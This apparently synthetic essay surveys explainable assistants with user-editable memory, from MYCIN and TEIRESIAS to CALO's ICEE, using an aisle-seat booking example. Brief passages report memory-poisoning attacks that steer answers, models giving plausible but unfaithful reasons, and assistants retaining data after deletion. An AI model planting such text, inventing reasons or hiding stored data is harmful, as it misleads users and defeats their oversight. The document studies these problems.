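# Assistants That Explain Their Actions and Let Users Edit Their Memory

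## What it means for an assistant to give reasons and let users edit its memory

A learning assistant is software that acts for a user and adapts to what it has learned from or about that user. Examples include mail programs that copy their owner's filing habits and chatbots that recall a diet or a deadline from a conversation months earlier. The knowledge these assistants store may be wrong or out of date.

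Users can ask such an assistant why it did something and get a reason in plain language. They can also read what it has stored about them and change it. Neither feature is new. Rule-based programs that advised doctors in the 1970s could show the rules behind a conclusion. But both features now matter to far more people because consumer chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude keep preferences and past conversations between sessions, as Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026) note in *HEAMS*, a framework for testing the memory of AI agents.

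### The aisle seat

Suppose a traveller, Ana, has a sore knee in March and asks her assistant for an aisle seat so that she can stretch her leg. The assistant books it and stores the note "prefers the aisle". By June her knee has healed, but when she asks for a flight to Lisbon, the assistant books the aisle again, though she likes to look out of the window.

When Ana asks why the assistant chose an aisle seat, a useful answer identifies the cause, a stored note listing the aisle as her preference. She can then rule out other causes, such as the airline assigning the seat or the window seats selling out, and she knows what to look for in her list of notes. The note she finds there is a memory entry, a separately stored piece of text that the assistant can insert into its working context later. If the list also gives the entry's provenance, or where it came from, Ana can see how the mistake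 arose. She did ask for the aisle, but the assistant got the scope wrong, meaning the range of situations in which the entry should apply. It applied her request about one trip to all of her trips.

Instead of deleting the entry, Ana could rewrite it as "wanted the aisle in March because of a knee injury", or replace it with "prefers the window", and the assistant may act differently on each wording. *Fortunate Recall* (2026), a design for chatbot memory, is meant to catch such errors earlier. It gives every fact a readable category, such as core identity, current context or preferences that apply when relevant, and users can correct a wrong category. This would have helped Ana only if the program had filed her request under current context, because filing it under preferences would have led to the same booking.

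She still has to check the next booking, because the new wording on the screen does not prove that the assistant acts on it. Traces of the old fact may survive elsewhere. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) gives the example of a chat in which a user removes earlier messages about their location, but two later messages still reveal it. Similarly, a March message thanking the assistant for the legroom could lead it to book an aisle seat again.

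### Rules, weights and text

How easily Ana can make her correction depends on how the assistant stores its knowledge. A rule-based assistant might store a line such as "if the task is a flight, request an aisle seat". She can read and change that line, but if there are many rules, she may not foresee how the new version interacts with the others.

Other assistants store numerical weights. A simple mail sorter might hold one number for each word, such as how strongly "invoice" counts towards the folder "Finance", which a user can understand and adjust. A large neural network has billions of weights, and no single weight represents Ana's seat. Training adjusts them together in many small steps, so the contribution of each piece of data is spread across many weights, as CNIL, France's data protection authority, explains in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026).

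Developers can fine-tune the network, which means training it further, on a corrected fact, but this also changes some of its answers about connected facts. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught four openly available models altered facts, such as that Lyon is the capital of France. For each fact they used 150 question-and-answer pairs, plus 500 on other matters to protect what the model already knew. They then repeated questions about connected facts that the model had previously answered correctly. In the nine-tenths of cases where the names involved looked little alike, about 35% of those answers had become wrong. Training on a user's seat preference might do less damage than training on these false statements about the world. There is also a difficulty in principle, because some connected facts should change with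 the correction and others should stay the same. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) gives the example of a person who changes teams, where facts that depend on the team must change but the person's nationality must not.

Text entries avoid most of this because they sit outside the network. The model receives them as input, like the user's message, so if Ana changes an entry, the next input contains the new words and the model's weights stay the same. The CNIL accordingly treats a system connected to a knowledge base as a special case, in which it is technically possible for people to exercise their rights over the data. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory in language models, also covers forms between text and weights, including graphs of linked facts and memory held in a network's internal activations.

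### How a text memory works

Text memory begins with extraction, in which the program selects what to keep from a conversation. *Memory in the LLM Era* (2026) distinguishes systems that archive the raw messages, have a language model summarise them, or break them into triples of subject, relation and object. Ana's trouble started at this step, when the program reduced a request to three words and dropped the reason for it. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash (2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users and found that the system had created 96% of them without being asked. Dash judged 84% to be directly grounded in what the user had said. That is fairly reassuring about whether the system invents entries, but less so about whether entries apply more broadly than users intended, since "prefers the aisle" could well count as grounded.

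Before storing new text, many systems compare it with what they already hold. Mem0, one of the systems Goel and colleagues tested, uses a language model to decide whether to add, update or remove a record, or ignore the new information. The program then saves the text, often with a date and an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning.

When Ana makes a new request, the program computes an embedding for it and retrieves the entries whose embeddings are closest. Closeness is often measured by the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, treated as vectors *q* and *m*. This is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, (*q* · *m*) / (|*q*| |*m*|). Values near 1 indicate similar meaning. Goel and colleagues had their systems return the top ten results.

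The last step is insertion, in which the software adds the retrieved text to the model's context, the whole input from which the model produces its next output. In one arrangement that Goel and colleagues describe, the program retrieves and inserts text automatically before every turn and stores the exchange afterwards. In another, the model controls when its memory is searched. Either way, an entry can sit in the store for months without affecting anything. To answer her question, Ana therefore needs to know whether the program retrieved the entry for the Lisbon booking, not just whether the entry existed.

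### Reasons from a record and reasons composed on request

A program that logs its operations can answer her from the log. The log will show that the program retrieved the aisle entry, placed it in the context and then sent the airline a request for an aisle seat. A fixed template can turn those lines into a sentence. The testing framework of Goel and colleagues logs every memory operation, together with the sequence of messages and tool calls. Such a log is good evidence of what the program did, but the model might have chosen the aisle without the entry. Running the booking again with the entry removed would help to test this.

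The alternative is to let the model compose an answer when Ana asks. That answer will probably read better, but it may have no connection with the log. *The Illusion of Competence* (Sieker, Junker and colleagues, 2024) gives a clear example. It describes a test in which systems that answer questions about pictures, and justify their answers, received greyscale versions of colour images. When asked about the season in one photograph, a system answered "fall" and cited green trees and dry grass. The image it received had no green in it, so this reason, though plausible, could not have been a report of what the system had detected.

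A faithful explanation gives a reason that actually caused the action, and a complete explanation includes every important influence on it. "You prefer the aisle" could be faithful but incomplete if the assistant also passed over the window seats because they cost more. Researchers have built tests of whether a language model's stated reasons are its real ones, but Ana sees only the sentence and cannot run them. A model's description of what it has stored can also be inaccurate or incomplete. When Goel and colleagues had agents describe their memory on a given topic, the best system scored 84% for completeness and accuracy, and the weakest scored 66%.

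### Why offer the two features

The simplest argument for explanations and editable memory is that they expose errors. Ana's entry was an honest mistake, but an attacker can also plant text in a memory to steer later answers. When Goel and colleagues tested 360 such attacks on their own prototype, it gave uninfluenced answers only 40% of the time without a filter to screen the entries. Editing also lets users direct what the assistant learns instead of waiting for it to infer the right thing from more bookings.

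Explanations might also help users match their trust to the assistant's reliability. Ana may reasonably keep trusting it with flight times while checking the seats it picks. This is part of the reason for *Guideline 11* of Microsoft's design guidelines for AI products, which is to "make clear why the system did what it did". An explanation may be local, covering one output, or global, covering the whole system. The guideline also cautions that the mere presence of an explanation has been shown to raise trust and may lead people to rely on a system when it is wrong.

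People also have a claim over statements about themselves, whether or not correcting those statements improves the assistant's bookings. Article 16 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles them to have inaccurate personal data corrected "without undue delay" and incomplete data completed. The right to completion fits Ana's case well, because her entry lacked a reason and a date. In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) propose that regulators require developers to let users inspect and edit an agent's memory, and not to bury the option deep in a settings menu.

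### Reasons for doubt

Reading reasons and tidying memory entries takes attention, which people use assistants to save. Feng and colleagues warn that a display of an agent's steps can overwhelm users if it is too detailed and give them too little for oversight if it is too sparse. Many people may never look at the reasons or entries. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025), only about 30% of participants who saw a slider for adjusting a social media feed used it, but they had just a minute to browse and little at stake.

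False reassurance seems the more serious worry. Users who see a tidy list of memories may assume it is complete, but Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) found in *FORGETMENOT* that the visible memory of five commercial assistants revealed about 20% less than they stored, and that all five could still disclose something after deletion. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) also notes that product controls usually only let users edit or disable memory, and rarely show where derived memories came from.

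Users also make mistakes. Annoyed by the Lisbon booking, Ana might write "never book the aisle" and regret it on an overnight flight. The assistant would be following her instruction exactly, and she might take longer to suspect the entry because she wrote it.

### How studies measure success

Some studies test the user's mental model, which is the user's understanding of how the assistant works and the basis for predicting its behaviour. A study can ask users to make such predictions, such as which seat the assistant will choose when Ana books for a colleague and its memory contains the entry "prefers the aisle". Sieker and colleagues instead asked 160 participants to rate a system's ability to recognise colours, shapes and materials. The participants saw the pictures in colour and didn't know that the system sometimes received them in grey. If the explanations had helped participants understand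 the system, their ratings for colour would have dropped on the grey items, while their other ratings would have changed less. Instead, explanations generally made participants think the system was more competent, regardless of how well it performed.

Other studies look at task results, such as how many bookings end up right and how long that takes. A good total can hide blind agreement with an accurate system, which is why researchers also measure appropriate reliance: accepting the output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *Explain To Decide* (2023) describes a method in which people decide first, then see the advice, then decide again. It yields two fractions:

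- relative AI reliance = cases in which the person switched to correct advice ÷ cases in which the person began wrong and the advice was right
- relative self-reliance = cases in which the person kept a correct answer ÷ cases in which the person began right and the advice was wrong

Someone who switches to follow good advice in 15 of 20 cases but holds firm against bad advice in only 4 of 10 scores 0.75 and 0.4. The method needs adapting for an assistant like Ana's, which acts before she has decided anything. Designers also cannot assume that explanations or similar aids will raise the scores. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that such interventions improved appropriate reliance in seven, harmed it in five and had no clear effect in six.

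The easiest measure to collect is participants' own rating of how well they understood the system, how much they trust it, or how much they felt in control. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), explanations written by a language model raised both perceived understanding and perceived trust. These ratings matter because people who feel helpless may stop using a tool, but the ratings measure only participants' impressions.

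Perceived control, or how far users feel they can steer an assistant, can rise even when they have no actual influence. *The Illusion of Control* (Vaccaro et al., 2018) found that people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it came with controls, whether or not the controls worked. Hsu and colleagues tested the same idea with 762 people and found a much smaller effect. Offering a slider raised satisfaction by about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, compared with roughly one point in the earlier work. Even so, among people who used a sham slider that only shuffled the feed, the estimated chance of feeling in control rose from 8% to 12%. The working slider did no better on this measure.

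Showing that control has improved requires asking an assistant for a particular change and observing what it does next. Goel and colleagues tested five memory systems this way, asking the agent each question before and after requesting a change to a fact. They counted a success only if the agent gave the old fact beforehand and only the updated answer afterwards, including for other facts that depended on it. No system succeeded on more than 3.66% of requests. For deletion, the best system succeeded on 47% of requests, but three of the five erased nothing. Some of the failures reflect how the researchers connected the systems to their framework, and all the requests were made in conversation with the agent. Goel and colleagues argue from these results that users should have a page where they can change entries directly, but they did not test one.

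## Reasons and corrections in the medical adviser MYCIN

SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT around 1970, was one of the first programs to give reasons for its actions. It moved toy blocks and pyramids around a simulated table in response to typed English. *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (Winograd, 1971) reproduces a conversation in which the user asked why the program had picked up a green pyramid, and kept asking why after each reply. The program gave a new reason each time: to get rid of the pyramid, to clean off the red cube underneath, to put that cube on a large green one, to build a stack and, finally, "because you asked me to".

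SHRDLU could explain its actions because it broke each command into goals and smaller goals, and kept parts of this tree in memory. It answered "why" with the goal one step up the tree and "how did you do it?" with the steps below. When the user asked why it had dropped a block that it had never dropped, the program found no such event in its record and replied that it could not explain the event. A language model composing a reason on request might invent one.

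A program that stacks blocks can explain an action just by naming its goal, since anyone can see that a cube must be clear before something can go on top of it. A doctor who takes advice from a program also needs to know what medical knowledge the advice is based on.

### From a diagnosis back to the evidence

Researchers at Stanford University developed MYCIN in the 1970s to help doctors identify the bacteria behind serious infections and choose antibiotics, though it never came into clinical use. Specialists supplied its medical knowledge as if-then rules. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) gives Rule 009 as an example: if an organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test) and round, there is strong evidence that it is *Neisseria*. The rule has a certainty factor of 0.8, which measures how strongly to believe the conclusion if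 the conditions definitely hold. When two rules supported the same conclusion with strengths *x* and *y*, MYCIN combined them as *x* + *y*(1 − *x*). Strengths of 0.6 and 0.5 gave 0.8, and the total could never exceed 1.

The program reasoned backwards from a goal, such as the identity of the organism, by trying the rules that could draw a conclusion about it. If it had not yet established whether a rule's condition held, doing so became a new goal, with rules of its own. It asked the doctor for facts that no rule could supply. It recorded its goals in a "history tree", along with the rules it had tried for each goal and whether each rule had succeeded or why it had failed.

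Three rules from a consultation that Scott and colleagues reproduce show how this worked. In simplified form:

- Rule 027 provides evidence about whether the organism can grow with or without oxygen.
- Rule 037 applies if the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen, and the patient did not catch the infection in hospital. It then concludes, with certainty 0.8, that the organism belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae, which includes *E. coli*.
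- Rule 003 applies if the culture came from a sterile source and the organism shares certain properties with a known member of its family. It then concludes, with certainty 0.9, that the organism is that member.

After fourteen other questions, MYCIN asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. Instead of answering, the doctor typed WHY. The program replied that the answer would help determine the organism's family, and printed Rule 037, separating the three conditions it had already established from the one still open. When the doctor typed WHY again, the program gave the higher-level reason, which was that it needed the family to identify the organism by Rule 003.

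The HOW command let the doctor ask how the program had reached a conclusion. When the doctor asked how it had established that the organism could grow with or without oxygen, the program cited Rule 027, which had assigned a certainty of 0.8 to that conclusion and 0.2 to the organism living only without oxygen. When the doctor asked the same about the staining result, the program replied "You said so" and gave the number of the question the doctor had answered.

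The developers built all of MYCIN's rules from a library of 60 basic functions, each with an English template, so the program could explain any rule, including a new one, by translating the code it ran into English. This almost guaranteed that the explanations matched the rules, whereas explanations written separately could have gone out of date when someone changed a rule.

Doctors could also ask about things that had played no part in the advice. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) describes a consultation in which the doctor asked whether MYCIN had considered that the patient might be taking steroids. The program replied that Rule 543 could have used this fact, but that it had already ruled out steroids. When the doctor asked further, it traced this conclusion to the doctor's own answer to question 23, about whether the patient's defences against infection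 were weakened. A doctor who had answered that question carelessly could have spotted the mistake at this point.

### Correcting a conclusion with TEIRESIAS

Once specialists could see which rule led to a wrong conclusion, they could repair it without programming by using TEIRESIAS, a program that Randall Davis built to work with MYCIN. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) records one repair in full. Davis had created the fault himself by deleting a rule, so the record shows how the procedure works but not how often it would succeed on faults that arise naturally.

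MYCIN had concluded that *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* were the likely causes of a patient's bloodstream infection. The doctor replied that *Pseudomonas* should not be on the list and that two other bacteria, *Klebsiella* and *Proteus*, were missing. TEIRESIAS offered to guide the search for the errors and started with *Pseudomonas*. It displayed Rule 184, which had put *Pseudomonas* on the list. Under this rule, there is weak evidence for *Pseudomonas* when the organism's family is unknown and its stain, shape and response to oxygen fit.

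The doctor confirmed that the rule was correct but said it should not have applied here, because MYCIN should have worked out that the family was Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS then displayed two rules that might have established this and marked the condition on which each had failed. One failed because it covered only infections caught in hospital. The doctor judged that both rules were correct and that neither should have applied to this patient, so a rule was missing.

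By now the doctor only had to supply a rule that would identify this family in this patient, a much narrower task than describing what MYCIN ought to know about blood infections. He typed two conditions, that the infection was primary bacteraemia (a type of bloodstream infection) and that the site was one of the sterile sites. He typed the conclusion that there was evidence of 0.8 for Enterobacteriaceae.

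TEIRESIAS turned these lines into code by looking for keywords and using its expectations about the content of such a rule, without analysing the grammar. It then translated the code back into English for the doctor to approve. The first attempt had four conditions instead of two. The word "infection" alone had produced two of them, including one about catching the infection in hospital, which the doctor had never mentioned. He fixed the rule in a simple editor, at one point deleting the wrong condition and restoring it. Without the translation back into English, he would have had no way of noticing that the program had misinterpreted his rule.

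TEIRESIAS then compared the new rule with similar ones, using "rule models" it had built from the existing rules. These models summarised which attributes rules on a given subject usually mention and which tend to occur together. Most rules about an organism's family that mention the site of the culture and the infection also mention where the organism entered the body. The new rule did not, so TEIRESIAS offered to add a condition and suggested the digestive tract, the point of entry in this patient's case. The doctor accepted, but he rejected a second suggestion that the rule should also draw a conclusion about the organism's identity, as similar rules did.

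This check can catch an oversight, but it relies on comparison with other rules, without any medical understanding. It would flag a correct but unusual rule and miss a mistake that the existing rules shared. The doctor accepted a suggestion that made his rule narrower, but the procedure did not test whether the rule needed to be narrower.

TEIRESIAS checked that the conditions did not contradict each other, asked the doctor why he had added the rule, and stored his reason. It then reran the consultation using the saved answers. The list no longer included *Pseudomonas* but now included *Klebsiella* and *Proteus*. The new rule had corrected all three errors because, with the family known, Rule 184 no longer applied and another rule that depended on the family did. But the rerun covered only this patient, so it would not have shown whether the new rule made the advice for other patients worse.

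Anyone could later type INFO 383 to see who had written the rule, when, for which patient and why. Davis required a reason because specialists on the project had sometimes found old rules that seemed to make little sense. Ana's note about aisle seats had no such record of its origin.

### What doctors asked for

In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe (1981) asked 146 doctors to rate fifteen possible features of a computer adviser on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). Of the doctors, 85 had registered for a course on medical computing at Stanford. The other 61 came from a random sample of 149 doctors on the Stanford faculty or practising nearby who had not signed up for the course.

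| Feature | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Explains its decisions to doctors | 1.42 |
| Is portable and available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| Displays an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| Learns automatically from experts | 0.84 |
| Never makes an error in treatment planning | −0.25 |
| Never makes an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |

The doctors rated explanation highest of the fifteen features. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that doctors would reject a program that gave advice dogmatically, however accurate it was. The ratings do not quite establish this, because the doctors rated each feature separately and did not have to choose between a more accurate program and one that explained itself better. Saying that an adviser need not be perfect also does not imply that accuracy matters less than explanation. Finally, the doctors were giving opinions about programs in general,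 and a busy doctor might never type WHY in practice.

The doctors' demands were fairly stable, though. Different groups gave similar answers, and the half of the course participants who repeated the questionnaire afterwards ranked the features in the same order. They also became more demanding, with the average rating across all features rising from 0.44 to 0.72.

### What a rule leaves out

William Clancey found MYCIN's explanations less satisfactory when he tried to teach medical students with them. His program GUIDON used MYCIN's rules as course material, but students needed to know things the rules did not contain. One rule says not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. MYCIN could display this rule but had no record of the reason for it, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and can permanently blacken the teeth. A doctor who knows this can weigh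 discoloured teeth against the danger of an untreated infection, but the rule alone gives no basis for deciding when to make an exception.

The problem lies partly in how MYCIN interpreted WHY. Clancey explains that the program searched for the rule that needed the fact and the goal that the rule served. It couldn't answer a doctor who meant "why is this rule true?" or justify the order of its questions. It might ask about alcoholism before steroids simply because someone had entered the alcoholism rule first. A human specialist often has a strategy for ordering questions, which a student would want to learn.

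Adding the missing reasons is hard because any causal explanation can go into more detail. An explanation of the tetracycline rule could go from teeth to the chemistry of bone and then to the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey argued that people are satisfied once an explanation connects to something they already understand, such as harm to the patient's body. He wrote a program that related MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis to the usual course of an infection, in which bacteria enter the body, travel to a site, multiply and cause symptoms. Its explanation for the rule linking alcoholism to one type of meningitis was that alcoholics may breathe secretions from the mouth and throat into their lungs, and that their defences are weaker.

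Clancey also noticed that a reason can be useful without being true. Learning that "bacteria eat glucose" helped medical students remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis, even after biologists had discredited the explanation. A false explanation could therefore score well on a test of whether users can predict a program's behaviour.

William Swartout similarly objected to explanations that paraphrase a program's code, because programmers need medical knowledge to decide what the program should do but usually leave that knowledge out of the code. To address this, his XPLAIN system (1983) wrote the advisory program itself, using medical facts and general principles for treating patients. It derived the program's steps one by one and recorded the facts and principles behind each step.

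Swartout applied this to advice on digitalis, a heart drug that is dangerous in too high a dose. An ordinary program could report that it lowers the dose when a patient has high blood calcium. XPLAIN could also explain that high calcium and digitalis both make the heart more likely to produce extra beats, which can lead to a fatal disturbance of its rhythm. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) had meanwhile described a prototype that reasoned from causal rules and adjusted its explanations to the user.

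XPLAIN can give such explanations only if someone first writes down the underlying medicine. If that account is wrong, XPLAIN will derive faulty advice and justify it convincingly.

Ye and Johnson (1995) gave ten experienced and ten novice auditors the conclusions of a simulated expert system and asked them to judge whether the conclusions were reasonable. The system offered three types of explanation: a trace of the rules, a justification of why the reasoning was sound, and an account of the overall strategy. Justifications did the most to persuade the auditors to accept the conclusions, which supports Clancey and Swartout's view of what users miss in a rule trace. But twenty people is a small sample, and the experiment measured acceptance, which is desirable only when the advice is right. It doesn't show whether a good justification would help an auditor reject a bad conclusion.

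### Finding the decisive facts by replaying a decision

Rule traces can also be far too long. *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (W. Lewis Johnson, 1994) describes Debrief, a system that explained the decisions of a simulated fighter pilot. More than 6,000 rules fired in a typical mission, and a trainee would have learned very little from a list of them. Approaches like Swartout's did not suit the task either, because researchers were still working out how to represent such a pilot's knowledge and strategies.

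Debrief instead explained decisions by experimenting on them. During the mission, it recorded how the situation had changed each time the pilot program made an important decision. When a user later asked about one, such as the decision to start using weapons against an unknown aircraft, Debrief reconstructed the situation and ran the pilot program on it, disconnected from the flight simulator. It first checked that the program made the same decision again. Then it removed facts one at a time, reran the program, and concluded that a fact had mattered if removing it changed the decision.

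Explaining the weapons decision took seven runs. Two established that the other aircraft mattered, and five identified which facts about it were relevant, including that it was known to be hostile and that the rules of engagement allowed an attack. The reruns also showed that in a slightly different situation, the pilot program would have flown towards the other aircraft to close the distance. Debrief stored its findings, so it could explain similar decisions later with fewer runs.

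Johnson tried the system with US Naval Reserve fighter pilots, who found the explanations very helpful for checking the simulated pilot's behaviour. He gives no figures, and he used the sessions to improve the system rather than to compare it with another. The pilots often wanted to question statements in the explanations, for example by asking why the program believed it had permission to attack. Johnson therefore let users ask about beliefs, and Debrief answered these questions by the same method.

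But the reruns can miss decisive facts. Johnson notes that Debrief might not detect that a decision depended on something being absent, such as a second enemy aircraft, unless the developers had represented the absence explicitly. Removing facts one at a time can also miss causes when each is sufficient on its own. If Ana's assistant held both "prefers the aisle" and "needs legroom", and either note was enough to produce an aisle booking, deleting either one alone would change nothing, and the test would wrongly rule out both notes.

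## Explaining learned tasks in the office assistant CALO

MYCIN and Debrief based their explanations on knowledge that people had written by hand. When an assistant learns from its user, nobody has written down the knowledge behind its actions, so it needs another source for its reasons. In the early 1990s, Pattie Maes and Robyn Kozierok of the MIT Media Laboratory built mail and calendar agents that justified a suggestion by pointing to similar situations in which the user had done the same thing.

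In a 1994 article, Maes asked how an agent could acquire the knowledge to help its user, and how the user could feel comfortable delegating tasks to it. *Agents*, Brandeis University's lecture notes on the article, gives her objections to two alternatives to a learning agent. Users who write their own rules have to trust their own programming. If experts supply the knowledge, users may not know how the agent works or what its limits are. Maes and Kozierok (1993) argued in *Learning Interface Agents* that an agent that starts with little knowledge and improves slowly gives its user time to form a mental model of it.

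### Reasons taken from past cases

The agents stored each situation with the action the user took. For a mail message, the situation included the sender, the keywords in the subject line and whether the user had replied. *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings* (Kozierok and Maes, 1992) reports that the calendar agent recorded 32 details of each meeting and the user's schedule around it.

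When a new invitation arrived, the agent measured its distance from every stored case by adding up the differences between their details, giving more weight to details that had been associated with a particular action in the past. If Ana nearly always accepted meetings called by her director, for example, the name of the person calling the meeting would count heavily. The agent then took the five closest cases and scored each possible action by summing 1/*d* over the cases with that action, where *d* is the distance. It predicted the action with the highest score.

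Suppose Ana accepted four of the five closest invitations, at distances 2, 4, 5 and 10, and declined one at distance 4. Accepting scores 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.05 and declining scores 0.25, so the agent predicts that she will accept. It also calculates its confidence:

confidence = (1 − (*a*/*p*) / *b*) × *t*/5

Here *a* is the distance to the closest case with the predicted action, *p* is the number of nearby cases with that action, *b* is the distance to the closest case with a different action, and *t* is the total number of nearby cases. For Ana's invitation, this gives (1 − (2/4)/4) × 5/5, or about 0.88.

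Ana could set two thresholds for each type of action. The agent made a suggestion above the "tell-me" threshold, and above the higher "do-it" threshold it acted without asking and listed the action in a report. With a do-it threshold of 0.8, the agent would accept this invitation for her. She could choose a higher threshold for actions that were hard to reverse.

If Ana asked why, the agent would say that the situation resembled an earlier one in which she had taken the same action, and it could point out the similarities. This explanation needs no technical vocabulary. For her aisle seat, mentioning the March booking might also have reminded her of the sore knee. But the explanation could easily be incomplete, because the prediction depends on up to five cases and on weights calculated from the whole memory. A user who sees one similar meeting cannot tell which of the 32 details made it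 count as similar.

The calendar agent also used its explanations to collect corrections. After a wrong prediction, it told the user why it had made it and asked whether it had given too much or too little importance to something, such as a participant or the topic. If Ana accepted a meeting that the agent had predicted she would decline, and said it had given the organiser too little importance, the agent raised the organiser's rating slightly. She could also change the ratings by hand.

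Users of such agents could also view and edit the stored cases. The University of Waterloo's *Intelligent Agents*, lecture notes on Maes's work, lists features for browsing what the agent knows and telling it to forget. The University of Calgary's *Criteria for Building Interface Agents*, a 1995 student report, recommends an interface for editing the memory to correct an agent's misconceptions. Deleting a single case might change little, though. If Ana deleted the closest of her four accepted meetings, the other three would still outweigh the one she declined.

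Kozierok and Maes tested the calendar agents on several months of invented meetings, based on a professor, her director and six students. All seven agents they tested learned to make mostly correct predictions and assigned low confidence to almost all of the wrong ones. Because the users were simulated, the test could not show whether the explanations helped anyone.

The agents could explain by example because they kept their examples. A news filter from the same group kept only each document's final score, so it could not explain its choices. A page on future work from the MIT Media Lab suggests also saving the five terms that contributed most to the score. Designers therefore have to decide before an assistant acts what it should be able to explain, because it may otherwise discard the evidence.

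### An assistant with many parts

That decision was harder for CALO, the Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes. In the 2000s, 22 organisations developed this office assistant under the Personalized Assistant that Learns programme, run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Some of CALO's knowledge came from people and some from learning programs, and it combined logical deduction with software for carrying out tasks. A user might want to ask about any of these without knowing which part of CALO was responsible.

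McGuinness, Glass and colleagues, in *Explaining Task Processing in Cognitive Assistants That Learn* (2007), describe the system they built to answer such questions, the Integrated Cognitive Explanation Environment, or ICEE. Their example is an assistant that has to buy a laptop. Its procedure has three steps:

1. **GetQuotes:** obtain three quotes from three different sources.
2. **GetApproval:** get a representative of the approving organisation to sign a form.
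3. **SendOrderToPurchasing:** send a requisition form to the purchasing department.

A program called SPARK carried out tasks like this one. SPARK follows the belief-desire-intention model, in which an agent has beliefs about the world, goals it is meant to achieve, and intentions, which are the goals and procedures it is currently pursuing. People wrote some of SPARK's procedures, and CALO learned others partly or completely.

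### How ICEE built an answer

Suppose the quotes are in, the assistant is waiting for the signature, and the user asks why it is doing GetApproval. ICEE first identifies the type of question, because different explainers handle questions about tasks and questions about logical conclusions. For a question about a task, software connected to SPARK then records SPARK's current state and the earlier decisions that led to it.

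To build the snapshot, the software queries SPARK for its current intentions, then for the procedure that produced each one, then for the conditions that held before that procedure could start. It repeats these queries until it has collected everything that supports the current intentions. McGuinness and colleagues had to extend SPARK to supply this information, including how each procedure had been written or learned and what the assistant might do next.

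The software saves the results in a database whose format does not depend on SPARK. Developers could make ICEE explain a different task program by writing only a new connection to that program.

From the database, ICEE builds a justification in the form of a logical proof. The conclusion is that the assistant is currently carrying out the task, and three statements support it:

- **Relevance:** the task serves a goal that the user already knows about and accepts. GetApproval is part of buying the laptop.
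- **Applicability:** the conditions for starting the task held when it started. The assistant had obtained its three quotes.
- **Termination:** the conditions for ending the task do not all hold yet. Nobody has signed the form.

MYCIN's answers to WHY already covered relevance. But MYCIN explained how it reached a conclusion, whereas CALO's tasks could take days and depend on other people. A user whose laptop hasn't arrived probably knows why the assistant wanted approval and would rather learn that the form is still unsigned. McGuinness and colleagues thought earlier work on explanation had largely left out termination and the distinction between relevance and applicability.

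The whole proof would be too much to show at once, so ICEE selects an explanation strategy that determines which part to present. The simplest strategy for a "why" question is to say which larger task the current step serves. For example, ICEE might explain that the assistant is trying to buy a laptop and that GetApproval is one step in that. Other strategies present the conditions for starting or finishing a task, or the source of the information. The design allowed the choice of strategy to depend on the situation, past exchanges and a model of the user, though in 2007 that model contained only the user's preferences.

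ICEE then suggests follow-up questions. After the answer about GetApproval, the user could ask why the assistant was buying a laptop, why it had not finished the step, why the purchase required approval, when it would finish or what sources it had used. The first answer is deliberately short and incomplete, and the suggested questions let users ask for what it left out. The suggestions also mean that users don't have to learn which questions the system can handle.

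ICEE gets its reasons from SPARK's record, without the reruns that Debrief needs. But it reports the conditions written into a procedure without testing whether the procedure is any good.

This matters most for procedures that the assistant has learned. Suppose CALO had learned its three steps by watching someone buy an expensive server, and the user's department does not require approval for laptops. All three parts of the justification would still be true: GetApproval belongs to the procedure, the quotes have arrived, and the form is unsigned. The user could discover the mistake only by asking where the procedure came from.

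ICEE could answer questions about the source of a procedure. McGuinness and colleagues were still extending it to handle procedures that CALO had created or changed after instruction or demonstration, and to explain conflicts and failures. They do not describe a way for a user to correct a procedure from within an explanation. Maes's much simpler calendar agent did ask its user what it had got wrong.

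### What CALO's users asked for

To decide which questions ICEE should answer, McGuinness and colleagues studied ten people at SRI International, a California research institute that worked on CALO. The participants differed widely in age, background and experience with the system. Each used a CALO agent for various tasks over about two weeks, then answered a fixed script of questions, some in their own words and some by ranking. The researchers wanted to know what affected the participants' trust in the assistant and what the participants would like to ask it.

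Most participants complained that CALO was opaque. When they could not see the reasoning behind an action, they mistrusted the result. Even when a result looked reasonable, they wanted to check it, because they worried that CALO had based it on unsuitable information or too few examples.

Many users also complained that they did not know what information CALO had used, so they could not judge whether to believe a result. They said they could trust its results with little or no further checking if it explained its sources.

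A year later, Glass, McGuinness and Wolverton published the full analysis, *Toward Establishing Trust in Adaptive Agents* (2008). They identified eight themes that significantly affected users' trust and concluded that explanations could address most of the concerns users had raised.

The interviews are good evidence that explanations were worth building. The participants had used a real and complicated assistant for two weeks, so they described problems they had met, whereas the doctors who rated features for a medical adviser were mostly imagining how they would use it. Some complaints also have a fairly obvious remedy. If a user says "I don't know where this came from", the assistant can explain where it came from.

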